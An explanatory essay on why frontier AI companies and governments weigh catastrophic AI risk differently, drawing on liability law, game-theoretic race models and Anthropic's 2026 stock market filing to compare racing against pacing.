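# How the Incentives of AI Companies and States Diverge in an AI Race

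## What a developer and a state each gain and lose in an AI race

An AI race is a competition to build more capable artificial intelligence before a rival does. It involves both states and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. States, above all the United States and China, compete mostly through the developers on their soil, which they regulate, buy from and sometimes clash with. Racing means developing or releasing AI faster than safety work can keep up, to avoid falling behind. Pacing means deliberately slowing or pausing capability work so that safety work can catch up.

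People worry about an AI race because it could lead to catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or many billions of dollars, up to human extinction. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) gives the examples of a terrorist who uses AI to design a biological weapon and an AI system that escapes human control. No company or government wants either, but a company has less to lose from a catastrophe than a country does, and the two gain different things from speed. They can therefore agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still choose differently.

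### When it pays to race

The payoff of a choice is what an actor expects to gain from it minus what it expects to lose, counted by its own lights. That last condition matters a good deal, because a harm that falls on strangers may never enter the sum. An expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. So an actor races when

G > Δp × L

where G is the gain from speed, Δp is the probability of catastrophe that speed adds, and L is the loss the actor counts if the catastrophe happens.

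Suppose, using invented numbers, that going fast adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and that a company worth $1 trillion gains $50 billion by being early. The catastrophe would destroy the company, so the added risk is an expected loss of 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The gain is larger, so the company races. Its government gains more from the same speed, say $100 billion, because it benefits from wider economic growth and military strength as well as the company's profit. But the government counts $20 trillion of harm to its citizens, so its expected loss is $200 billion and it would rather hold back.

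With these figures, the company keeps racing until speed adds 5 points of risk, while the government wants it to stop at half a point.

If a rival will race whatever anyone else does, most of the danger already exists, and the government's own haste adds only 0.2 percentage points to the risk. Its expected loss from racing falls to $40 billion, less than the $100 billion gain, so it races too. The catastrophe would be just as large and the government cares just as much about its citizens, but it now believes that holding back would remove little of the danger.

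Elon Musk, who runs xAI, reasoned this way in remarks that Friedman quotes. Musk had gone slowly on AI and humanoid robots because he feared where they might lead, but he sped up after concluding that "it's happening whether I do it or not." This reasoning depends on the belief that the rival won't slow down in return. If the rival would, the government should compare its gain with all the risk that the two of them could remove together, which may be far more than 0.2 points. Two governments that each assume the worst of the other can both calculate correctly and end up in a world more dangerous than either wanted.

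### What a company counts

An externality is a cost of an actor's choice that falls on others instead of the actor. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Weil (2024) treats externalities as the central policy problem of frontier AI, arguing that training and releasing these systems creates risks, some of them catastrophic, that the developers do not bear. In the invented example, the company's haste causes $200 billion of expected harm, of which the company counts $10 billion. The other $190 billion is the externality. The internalized share is the fraction of a catastrophe's total cost that falls on the actor who caused it. Here the total cost is $20 trillion and the internalized share is 5%.

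Limited liability is part of the reason the share is so low. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so someone who put $10,000 into a company that ends up owing $5 trillion loses only the $10,000. The rule lets strangers pool money in large ventures, and for most ventures it does little harm. But it also means victims can usually collect only from the company itself. A company that has too little to pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof, and the damages it cannot pay do not deter it.

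Insolvency limits what a rich company pays only when the harm is very large, a point that the legal study *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes about insolvency in general. Friedman gives figures of about $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and, from one estimate, $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. If a company could turn $1 trillion of market value into cash, which it could not do in practice, it could pay for all of Katrina's damage but only a sixteenth of the pandemic's cost. The same company can therefore have an internalized share of 100% for one disaster and 6% for another, and the share is lowest for the disasters that people most want to prevent. Weil adds that a bad enough catastrophe might leave no working court to award damages.

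Insurance does not cover the losses that a bankrupt developer would leave unpaid. According to EconoFact, insurers often doubt that they could cover large AI losses because they have little data on such incidents and fear that the costs could be enormous. Companies also have little reason to pay for insurance against debts that bankruptcy would wipe out.

In the spring of 2026, Dean Ball applied this reasoning to Anthropic, then worth $800 billion. Ball is a policy analyst who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan and later joined OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). In a passage quoted in Ryan Baker's *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (2026), he imagined a malicious user carrying out a cyberattack with an Anthropic model and causing $5 trillion of damage. A lawsuit for the full amount would take the company far past insolvency, so Ball saw "little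 incentive" for it to prevent such an attack if prevention costs real money today. Even if a court held Anthropic responsible for all the damage, the company would bear at most 16% of it.

Ball's figure of $5 trillion is very high for a single cyberattack. It equals about ten years of damage from all cybercrime worldwide, which the technical report *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) puts at about $500 billion a year in its central estimate, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. But the argument needs only a loss well above the company's value, and $2 trillion would be enough.

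Baker accepted the structure of the argument but thought "little incentive" too strong, because a company's owners will pay something to avoid losing all of it, though less than everyone else would want them to. Baker supposed that the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, in which case removing that chance is worth $500 million to society. Baker also assumed that $400 billion of claims would bankrupt a company valued at $800 billion, because much of that value is goodwill, and so estimated the company's own interest in prevention at $40 million. That looks too low by half, because the owners of the bankrupt company would still lose the full $800 billion, which makes their interest $80 million. Either figure is a small part of $500 million.

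Baker then calculated how much the company would spend on safety, assuming each further dollar does less good than the one before. With $40 million at stake, it would spend $13.3 million, leaving a little over a fifth of the original risk. A company that counted the whole $5 trillion would spend $35.2 million and cut the risk to under a fiftieth of its original level. So a company with a twelfth of the proper incentive would still do more than a third of the proper spending, because the first dollars do the most good. This result is more encouraging than Ball's, but it depends on a company being able to buy safety cheaply. If the only effective precaution is to wait six months while a rival does not, the first dollars would barely reduce the risk.

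A company's value can also change quickly. By October 2026, Anthropic's planned listing valued it at about $2 trillion (Katie Couric Media, *Anthropic’s Record $2 Trillion Stock Market Listing Highlights the Growing Risks*, 2026). At that value, it would bear 40% of the losses from Ball's attack, up from 16%. Richer developers have more to lose, but they would need far more at stake for the gap to close. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a planner who cares about everyone counts a loss of 2D, and the leading developer becomes as cautious as the planner only when a regulator can make it pay the full 2D.

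A developer also gains from speed. Ball wrote in June 2026, in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, that new models earn their best margins in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Each week of delay cuts into the period in which a developer can recover what it spent. Friedman lists larger gains for the developer that arrives first, including a disproportionate share of the market and easier access to capital. A developer's reputation can win it customers if it is first and lose them after an accident. But neither a ruined reputation nor a lawsuit can cost shareholders more than the company is worth.

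Bankruptcy limits a founder's financial losses, but not what they lose by dying. People inside the companies do think about this risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who quit in September 2026, warning that frontier labs are "gambling with our lives", and a colleague who put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%.

Adding the lives of the company's owners and employees to the invented example changes the result only slightly. American regulators value a life saved at somewhat over $10 million. Suppose that 10,000 owners and employees would die in the catastrophe and that each values their own life at $10 million. The company's loss rises by $100 billion and its expected loss by $1 billion, to $11 billion, still well below the $50 billion gain. Each of the 10,000 would have to value their life at $400 million before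 the company held back. A billionaire founder might, but most of the shareholders and staff would not.

### What a state counts

Most of the gap between the firm and the state arises because a government counts its citizens' lives as part of the loss. At $10 million a life, the $20 trillion in the example represents 2 million deaths. A catastrophe that killed all of the about 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $3.4 quadrillion. Even 0.2 points of added risk would then mean an expected loss of $6.8 trillion, and a gain of $100 billion would no longer justify racing. A government that saw the danger this way would race only if it thought falling behind would be a disaster of similar size.

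Some state officials give heavy weight to military advantage. For a company, the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model can do, is the loss of a valuable product. In expert panels reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants also treated it as a strategic risk, because a stolen model could become someone else's weapon. They worried that security at many labs still resembled that of a start-up or a university. The panels repeatedly raised misaligned incentives and liability structures as a gap in how governments handle AI and cyber risk.

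Economic growth also gives governments a reason to favor speed. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment will be 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 and 2.5% in 2027. A government that ordered a long pause would immediately put some of that spending at risk, in return for a safety benefit that nobody could see.

Politicians who must face voters find that a bad trade. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Treasury minister, explains that voters notice a rescue, but a government cannot easily take credit for a disaster that never happened. His evidence is the coronavirus pandemic. Despite the warnings from SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika, many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020. In the worked example, suppose the next election leads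 a government to give the catastrophe half its true weight, counting a loss of $10 trillion instead of $20 trillion. Its expected loss from 1 percentage point of added risk falls to $100 billion, which equals its gain from speed, so it no longer has a reason to hold back.

States also care about controlling the companies. Leigh warns that a government or corporation with machine intelligence far beyond the human level could gain an advantage so large that ordinary political correction stops working. A government therefore has reason to fear its own leading developer's success, which the developer is unlikely to see as a loss. This fear can make the state want to slow the company down, or to take control of it and continue at the same speed.

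### What a state leaves out

A state does not represent everyone, though the comparison so far has treated it as if it did. The difference between the harm a state counts and the harm the whole world suffers is the state-to-world gap. The United States, for example, has about 4% of the world's people. If a catastrophe fell evenly on all of humanity and the US government counted only Americans, its internalized share would be 4%. Measured in lost output, the share would be nearer a quarter, because Americans produce far more than the average person.

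Suppose the $20 trillion in the invented example is the American share of a worldwide loss of $500 trillion. If a rival is racing anyway and American speed adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, the world's expected loss rises by $1 trillion. The American government counts only $40 billion of that, so it races to gain $100 billion. It counts twenty times as much loss as the company does, but the world loses twenty-five times as much as the government counts. On these numbers, moving the decision from a company to its government closes the smaller of these two gaps.

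Leigh describes human survival as a global public good, meaning that when one country makes extinction less likely, every country benefits, even those that paid nothing. Each government therefore has a reason to let others pay for safer laboratories or stronger AI safeguards. Leigh argues that companies and states both capture much of the upside of a dangerous technology and "bear only a fraction of the downside". Even a world government would leave out people not yet born, who cannot vote, sue or buy insurance. How much that matters depends on whether it is bad that people who could have existed never do, which philosophers dispute.

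All of these calculations depend on Δp, which nobody knows. Insurers can price house fires because, as Leigh notes, about 1 house in 300 burns each year and the records go back a long way. There are no comparable records for AI. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Leigh cites, the median answer for the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, puts the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event above 50%, according to Friedman. These are estimates of the total risk, but Δp is only the part that one actor's speed adds. When a company wants to race and a government wants it to stop, they may be counting different losses, or they may disagree about how dangerous the technology is. It is hard to tell which from outside, especially because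 the company earns more if it believes the lower estimate.

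## What formal race models say as the stakes grow

Nobody can yet measure how much risk one actor adds by rushing, but researchers can work out how that risk depends on what rivals do. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists disagree about whether competitors would slow down if AI became more dangerous, mostly because they make different assumptions about what a rival can see and how it can respond.

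### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work builds on. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

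A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it, so the cut gains it ε × se/µ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

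s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. Once every team has chosen this level, none can do better by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call that a Nash equilibrium.

With µ = 2 and maximum enmity, two teams choose full safety and run no risk of disaster. With five teams under the same conditions, each chooses a safety level of s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Teams choose more safety when enmity is lower. They also do so when µ is higher, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains them little.

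Armstrong and colleagues found, surprisingly, that teams take the most care when they know neither their own skill nor their rival's. For the same two teams, the chance of disaster is zero in that case, 33% if each learns only its own skill, and 42% if both also learn each other's. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead.

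Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own skill and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model that supports the usual case. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do more or less all the mental work humans can. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, they spend more of it on speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI's arrival to leave it worse off.

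In the 2013 model, by contrast, the payoff from a disaster can never fall below 0. A team with maximum enmity considers losing the race as bad as destroying the world, however large the destruction. Studying what happens as the stakes grow requires a model in which the loss from a disaster can grow too.

### A shared loss that does not deter

David Tan, a finance scholar, made that change in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which Tan revised in May 2026. Tan's players are two states, each able to deploy AGI. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π its AI is safe, and the two states split a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. With probability 1 − π the AI is unsafe, and each state loses D. Their expected payoffs are

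Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D is the same in both lines. To decide whether it would rather lead or follow, a state subtracts one line from the other, and the term disappears. It prefers to lead whenever the prize V is larger than

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The formula does not contain D, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the choice.

In an example with invented numbers, deployment costs $100 billion, the AI is safe with probability 90%, each state loses $5 trillion in a catastrophe, and the winner takes the whole $300 billion prize. The leader expects to gain $270 billion from the prize, lose $500 billion from the catastrophe and pay $100 billion, for a total of −$330 billion. The follower expects −$500 billion, so leading is $170 billion better. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the leader would expect −$4.83 trillion and the follower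 −$5 trillion, and leading would still be $170 billion better.

Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes at which a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. In the example, the region runs from $111 billion, above which leading is better than following, to $667 billion, above which the state expects to gain from deploying. With the larger catastrophe, the upper limit rises to about $5.7 trillion. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't change the decision to deploy, but it increases the loss the state should expect.

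Tan points out that nuclear deterrence differs from the AGI race because a state that does not launch its missiles normally survives. The destruction a nuclear war would cause is therefore a reason only against striking first. In the AGI race, a state that waits suffers the catastrophe anyway if its rival causes one.

The argument's weak point is that Tan has a state choose between leading and following at a single moment, with no option in which neither side deploys. That may be realistic for the last days of a race, when each side believes the other is about to act. The assumption fits a race with years left to run poorly, because in Tan's model π rises with the time spent on safety research. If waiting made the rival wait as well, both would face a smaller chance of disaster and D would matter again.

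Tan also considers a state that believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. The size of the catastrophe then does affect the choice, and a larger one favors going first. Suppose a state in the example puts its own chance of success at 90% and its rival's at 85%. Leading lowers its estimated chance of a $5 trillion loss by 5 percentage points, which is worth $250 billion. That is more than the $100 billion cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. If both states believe their own AI is safer, both will hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

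Tan proposes two remedies. One is a financial penalty that does not cancel out, because only the leader pays it. The penalty must reach 2D, or $10 trillion in the example, to make the leader as cautious as a planner who counts both states' losses. The leader would have to deposit the money in advance, since a court might not survive to collect it. Tan admits that nobody could post 2D for a global catastrophe, but argues that any smaller sum would still narrow the suicide region.

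The required deposit may be smaller than that. In Tan's formula, the leader loses the deposit only if a disaster happens, but Tan also suggests that the leader should forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. If the penalty is certain, it only has to equal the expected loss, 2(1 − π)D, which is $1 trillion in the example. That would still be hard to raise, but a large state could do it.

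The other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, an agreement to hand over part of any extraordinary profits from AI. If the follower gets nearly as much as the leader, neither has much reason to rush. In the example, the follower's share must be at least 45% for the racers to be as cautious as the planner, and at least 49.5% if the catastrophe is ten times as large. States in a race may not trust each other enough to sign and keep such an agreement.

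Tan doubts that a small AI disaster would frighten everyone into cooperating, as many people hope, because it would mostly persuade states that D is large, and D cancels out. It might even lead a state that thinks it is the safer of the two to speed up. Tan expects such a warning to work only if it leads governments to impose penalties or share the prize.

That conclusion is a little too strong even within the model, because a disaster could also lower the states' estimate of π, the chance that deployment succeeds, and π does not cancel. If π fell from 90% to 60%, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise from $111 billion to $167 billion. This effect is modest, but a bad enough accident could persuade both sides that the technology does not yet work.

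### A race in which companies can slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a gradual race between two AI companies. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, published the paper in September 2026, while AI executives were publicly calling for pacing. In the model, each company chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change its speed at any time. Each can also see how capable the other's AI is.

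Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable company is above the safety threshold, the level of capability that safety work can handle. The hazard, roughly the chance of a disaster per year, can rise as the company gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both companies' profits grow at rate α − β when they advance together at full speed. The companies discount future profits at a rate r greater than α − β.

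Suppose the companies start level with each other and with the safety threshold. If they pace together at speed g, they run no risk and their profits grow at g(α − β) a year. A stream of profits with steady growth is worth one divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. For each dollar of current annual profit, pacing is therefore worth

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race forever, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may cut them off. A constant hazard λ has the same effect on value as a higher discount rate, so racing is worth

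R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Since the true hazard may rise over time, Fudenberg and Koh define λ as the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same as it is under the true one. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the bottom of the first fraction is no larger than the bottom of the second. After canceling r and rearranging, that gives

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

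Pacing together is worthwhile when the yearly danger of racing is at least as large as the yearly growth in profits that both companies give up by pacing.

For example, let α = 0.5, β = 0.2, r = 0.4 and g = 0.5. Profits grow 30% a year if both companies race and 15% if both pace. Pacing is worth 4 years of current profit, while racing is worth 5 years at an effective hazard of 10% a year, 4 at 15% and 3.3 at 20%. Pacing is therefore better when the hazard is above 15%.

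The condition compares two joint choices by the companies, but each company controls only its own speed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore solve separately for the equilibria and find two cutoffs.

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), as in the condition, or 15% in the example. Below it, lasting joint pacing is not an equilibrium, because either company can race and guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 25% in the example. It is higher because a company that slows down alone still loses profit to a rival that keeps advancing. In the example, only racing is an equilibrium below 15%, both racing and pacing are from 15% to 25%, and only pacing is above 25%.

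At a hazard of 20%, both companies would be better off pacing, but each does better by racing if it expects the other to race. In one of the paper's examples, against a rival that never slows, a company with a small lead earns about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing, which is enough to keep the race going. The companies can escape the race if each promises to pace for as long as the other does and to race forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing.

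The companies must also start early enough. Suppose their capabilities are already ahead of safety and the hazard is a constant 20% a year. If they pause until safety catches up, they don't grow in the meantime and still face the danger from the models they have built. In this example, waiting beats racing only if safety can catch up within about seven months. If it takes longer, two rational companies would still race, even with full information.

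Secrecy makes pacing harder too. Companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough only months later. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a fixed delay between building a model and revealing it. A company that secretly races during the delay builds up a lead that its rival cannot erase by racing afterwards. With the example's numbers, joint pacing survives a delay of up to about two and a half years at a hazard of 20%, but only up to five months at 16%. It fails at any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and survives any delay if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as a candidate.

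Faster safety research and greater patience both favor pacing, but neither always prevents racing. When the hazard rises steadily with the distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies do.

All of these cutoffs assume that a company counts only its own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if companies counted any of the harm to society. A small extension of their model shows roughly how much easier. Suppose that the hazard is constant and that a disaster also costs the decision-maker K times its annual profit at the time. In the example, pacing together is then better once the hazard reaches 0.15/(1 + 0.25K). That is 15% a year for a company with K = 0, and about 0.6% for a government with K = 100, which could mean counting $5 trillion of harm against profits of $50 billion. The government's own gains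 from AI would raise its cutoff, but a state might still want a joint slowdown that its companies would not over a wide range of risks between 0.6% and 15%.

### Why the two models disagree about rising danger

Tan concludes that more danger would not slow the race, but Fudenberg and Koh conclude that it could. They disagree partly because Tan models a larger catastrophe, while Fudenberg and Koh model a more likely one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster that ends a company's profits costs the company the same whether it kills a thousand people or everyone. So neither model predicts that a company would take more care just because the harm to others grew.

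The other part concerns Δp, the risk that an actor's own haste adds. In Tan's model, if a state waits, its rival still deploys with the same chance of disaster. Waiting removes no risk, so Δp is zero and haste adds no expected loss, however large the disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can see its rival slow down and may slow down in return, so each company's restraint can remove the whole danger.

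An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), suggests that the most important of these assumptions is that companies quickly notice when a rival stops. In its model, a company that stops can never start again. If each company sees at once when the other stops, the race still ends at a definite point, no later than when the hazard outweighs the growth in profit from pushing on alone. If companies learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

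In *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome also depends on trust, because each company may suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the companies may either stop at once or race to the end. In the moderate case, faster detection can do harm at first, because it tempts each company to wait until the other has stopped.

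Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 finding that information is dangerous applies to teams that learn how close their rivals are and then choose their level of safety once. Fudenberg and Koh instead studied companies that learn what their rivals are doing and can still respond. Knowing that a rival is close behind makes a company hurry, while knowing that the rival has slowed down lets it slow down too. A useful monitoring scheme would therefore reveal how fast companies are moving but little about who is ahead.

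For now, the AI industry looks more like the gradual race. Companies release one model after another, and competitors catch up within months, as Ball observed. Tan's model would fit better if some future system gave its owner a permanent advantage. Tan expects monitoring to calm such a race early on but trigger a sprint at the end, when the slower side sees that it is about to lose.

Tan's states race to ruin even though they suffer all of D. Fudenberg and Koh's companies may not, although they care only about profit. In these models, whether players race to ruin depends less on which losses they count than on whether their restraint would change what their rivals do.

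### States that could agree to stop

Two other models let states choose restraint before the race reaches its last stage. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. The first country to reach AGI gains A and the other gains B. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

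Suppose winning is worth A = 10 to a country and losing is worth B = 2. If both countries develop normally, each has an even chance of winning and expects 6. If accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning to 75%, it expects 8 − c, where c is what it loses by accelerating. When c is less than 2, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. When c is more than 2, a country that expects its rival to hold back would rather hold back too, so the problem becomes whether each can trust the other to do so.

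But if the rival accelerates, holding back is worth 4 − c and accelerating is worth 6 − c. The cost c cancels, as in Tan's model, so accelerating is better however large c is. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while Tan describes a race already under way. Both can be right, and together they suggest that an agreement becomes much harder to reach once each side believes the other has started to accelerate.

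Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. They consider a moratorium on developing superintelligence, which is AI far better than humans at almost everything. Each of two states can pause, which is safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. Unlike in the 2013 model, C can be larger than 1.

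For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Pausing is much harder to arrange between unequal states. When one is far ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

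In this model, a large enough catastrophe deters both states from racing because a state that pauses can still win. When the states are equal, a pausing state wins 18% of the time against a rival that races, and no catastrophe follows when it does. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because a state that truly stopped would have no chance of winning, and its pause would remove none of the risk from a rival that carried on. The result therefore fits a state that develops AI slowly and carefully better than one that observes a moratorium.

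In the model, the same danger can also look different to a company and its government. A company worth $1 trillion that would gain $5 trillion by winning can lose at most its own value, which is 0.2 on this scale, so it races. A government that valued winning at $20 trillion and the catastrophe at $100 trillion would have C = 5, and it would pause if it trusted its rival. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving in this direction, citing the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. The declaration is weak evidence, because signing it required countries to give up almost nothing.

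### The internalized share at three stages

As AI becomes more capable, a company's value and the harm it could do are both likely to grow. The company's internalized share depends on which grows faster. The figures in the table are invented, and they assume that a court holds the company responsible for all the harm and that the company can turn its whole value into cash.

| Stage | Company's value | Total harm | Internalized share | Company's expected loss from 1 point of added risk | Total expected loss from 1 point of added risk |
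|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $0.5 trillion | $0.1 trillion | 100% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Middle | $1 trillion | $5 trillion | 20% | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Late | $2 trillion | $100 trillion | 2% | $20 billion | $1 trillion |

From the early stage to the late one, the company's loss from bankruptcy grows fourfold and the expected loss it counts grows twentyfold, but the total expected loss grows a thousandfold. If going fast always gains the company 5% of its value, it gains $25 billion at the early stage, $50 billion at the middle one and $100 billion at the late one, and it races at all three. If society gains the same amounts, the company's racing benefits society at the early stage, leaves it no better or worse off at the middle stage and badly harms it at the late one.

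*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that the judgment-proof problem affects how companies behave, and that compulsory insurance can improve matters. Insurance turns a distant loss into a premium that the company pays now. It could help at the middle stage if insurers were willing to cover $5 trillion. At the late stage, the harm is close to what the whole world produces in a year, and no insurer could pay it.

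The kind of loss changes as well as its size. If a company causes an accident early in the race, it bears the loss and its rival does not, so the whole loss is a reason not to rush. A catastrophe late in the race could destroy the rival too. The company would then bear only a tiny share of the harm, and it might expect to bear that share even if it slowed down.

### When the owners would die too

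In the most extreme case, a catastrophe kills the company's owners along with everyone else, so extinction might seem to be the one disaster that companies can be trusted to avoid.

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) contains a simple test of how much fear would be enough. Suppose that nobody else is building superintelligence. If you build it, you win with probability 1 − q and everyone dies with probability q. You should hold back if

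q > W / (W + D)

where W is how good winning would be for you and D is how bad dying would be. If dying is 9 times as bad as winning is good, you should hold back once the risk is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The post notes that Musk and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more.

According to *Racing to Ruin*, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis both said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if all their competitors paused. Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

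But the prize may grow along with the danger. A commenter on the post pointed out that superintelligence might cure aging, so the race could determine whether an individual dies in old age or lives almost forever. If winning is as good as dying is bad, holding back makes sense only when the risk of death exceeds 50%. The founder makes the decision, and a founder in poor health could reasonably accept a risk that would horrify a parent of young children.

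Even a founder who is terrified of dying may keep going if someone else will build the same thing, because fear of death makes L enormous but doesn't change Δp. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the model of competing firms, says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that companies suffer a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

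Fear of disaster should matter most to a company that is far ahead. If no rival could cause the same disaster for several years, nearly all of the immediate danger comes from the leader's own choices, so slowing down would reduce its owners' risk of dying. They have that option only while they are ahead, and slowing down would shorten their lead.

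## Anthropic's 2026 stock market filing and what a developer's owners stand to lose

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a registration statement, the document a company must give American regulators before it sells shares to the public. It describes how Anthropic makes money and what could ruin the company, which are the two sides of a developer's payoff. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in this document, so lawyers list every danger they can think of. A warning is therefore weak evidence that the managers expect the event, but the financial figures deserve more trust.

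### What Anthropic earns and owes

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times that of a year earlier. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses in corporate history, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for the increased value of its convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The operating loss, which excludes that charge, was $693 million, and the business generated $3.9 billion in cash.

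Anthropic amended the filing on November 2 to add its third-quarter results. Revenue for the quarter was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing power at short notice and took a $2 billion charge for matching donations.

By then the company had also committed to pay about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades for purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Some contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, and customers can cut their usage quickly. Missing some of these payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

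The shares went on sale at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). In October, some had expected a value of $2 trillion. When the sale closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) reported that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares. They paid about $94 billion for about 6% of the company. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would bear 30% of the losses from the $5 trillion cyberattack that Dean Ball imagined.

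### What a delay would cost the owners

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much caution would benefit Anthropic's owners. A catastrophe that destroyed the company would cost them $1.5 trillion, so each percentage point of added risk of such a catastrophe is an expected loss of $15 billion.

Suppose that holding back a model for three months costs a tenth of a quarter's revenue, or $1.7 billion. Nearly all of that would be lost profit, because the company has to pay for its computers anyway. The owners should accept the delay if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.11 percentage points. A society that stood to lose $5 trillion should accept it for a reduction of 0.034 points. The owners are less careful than society would like, but both thresholds are low, so a company that followed only its owners' interests would often wait.

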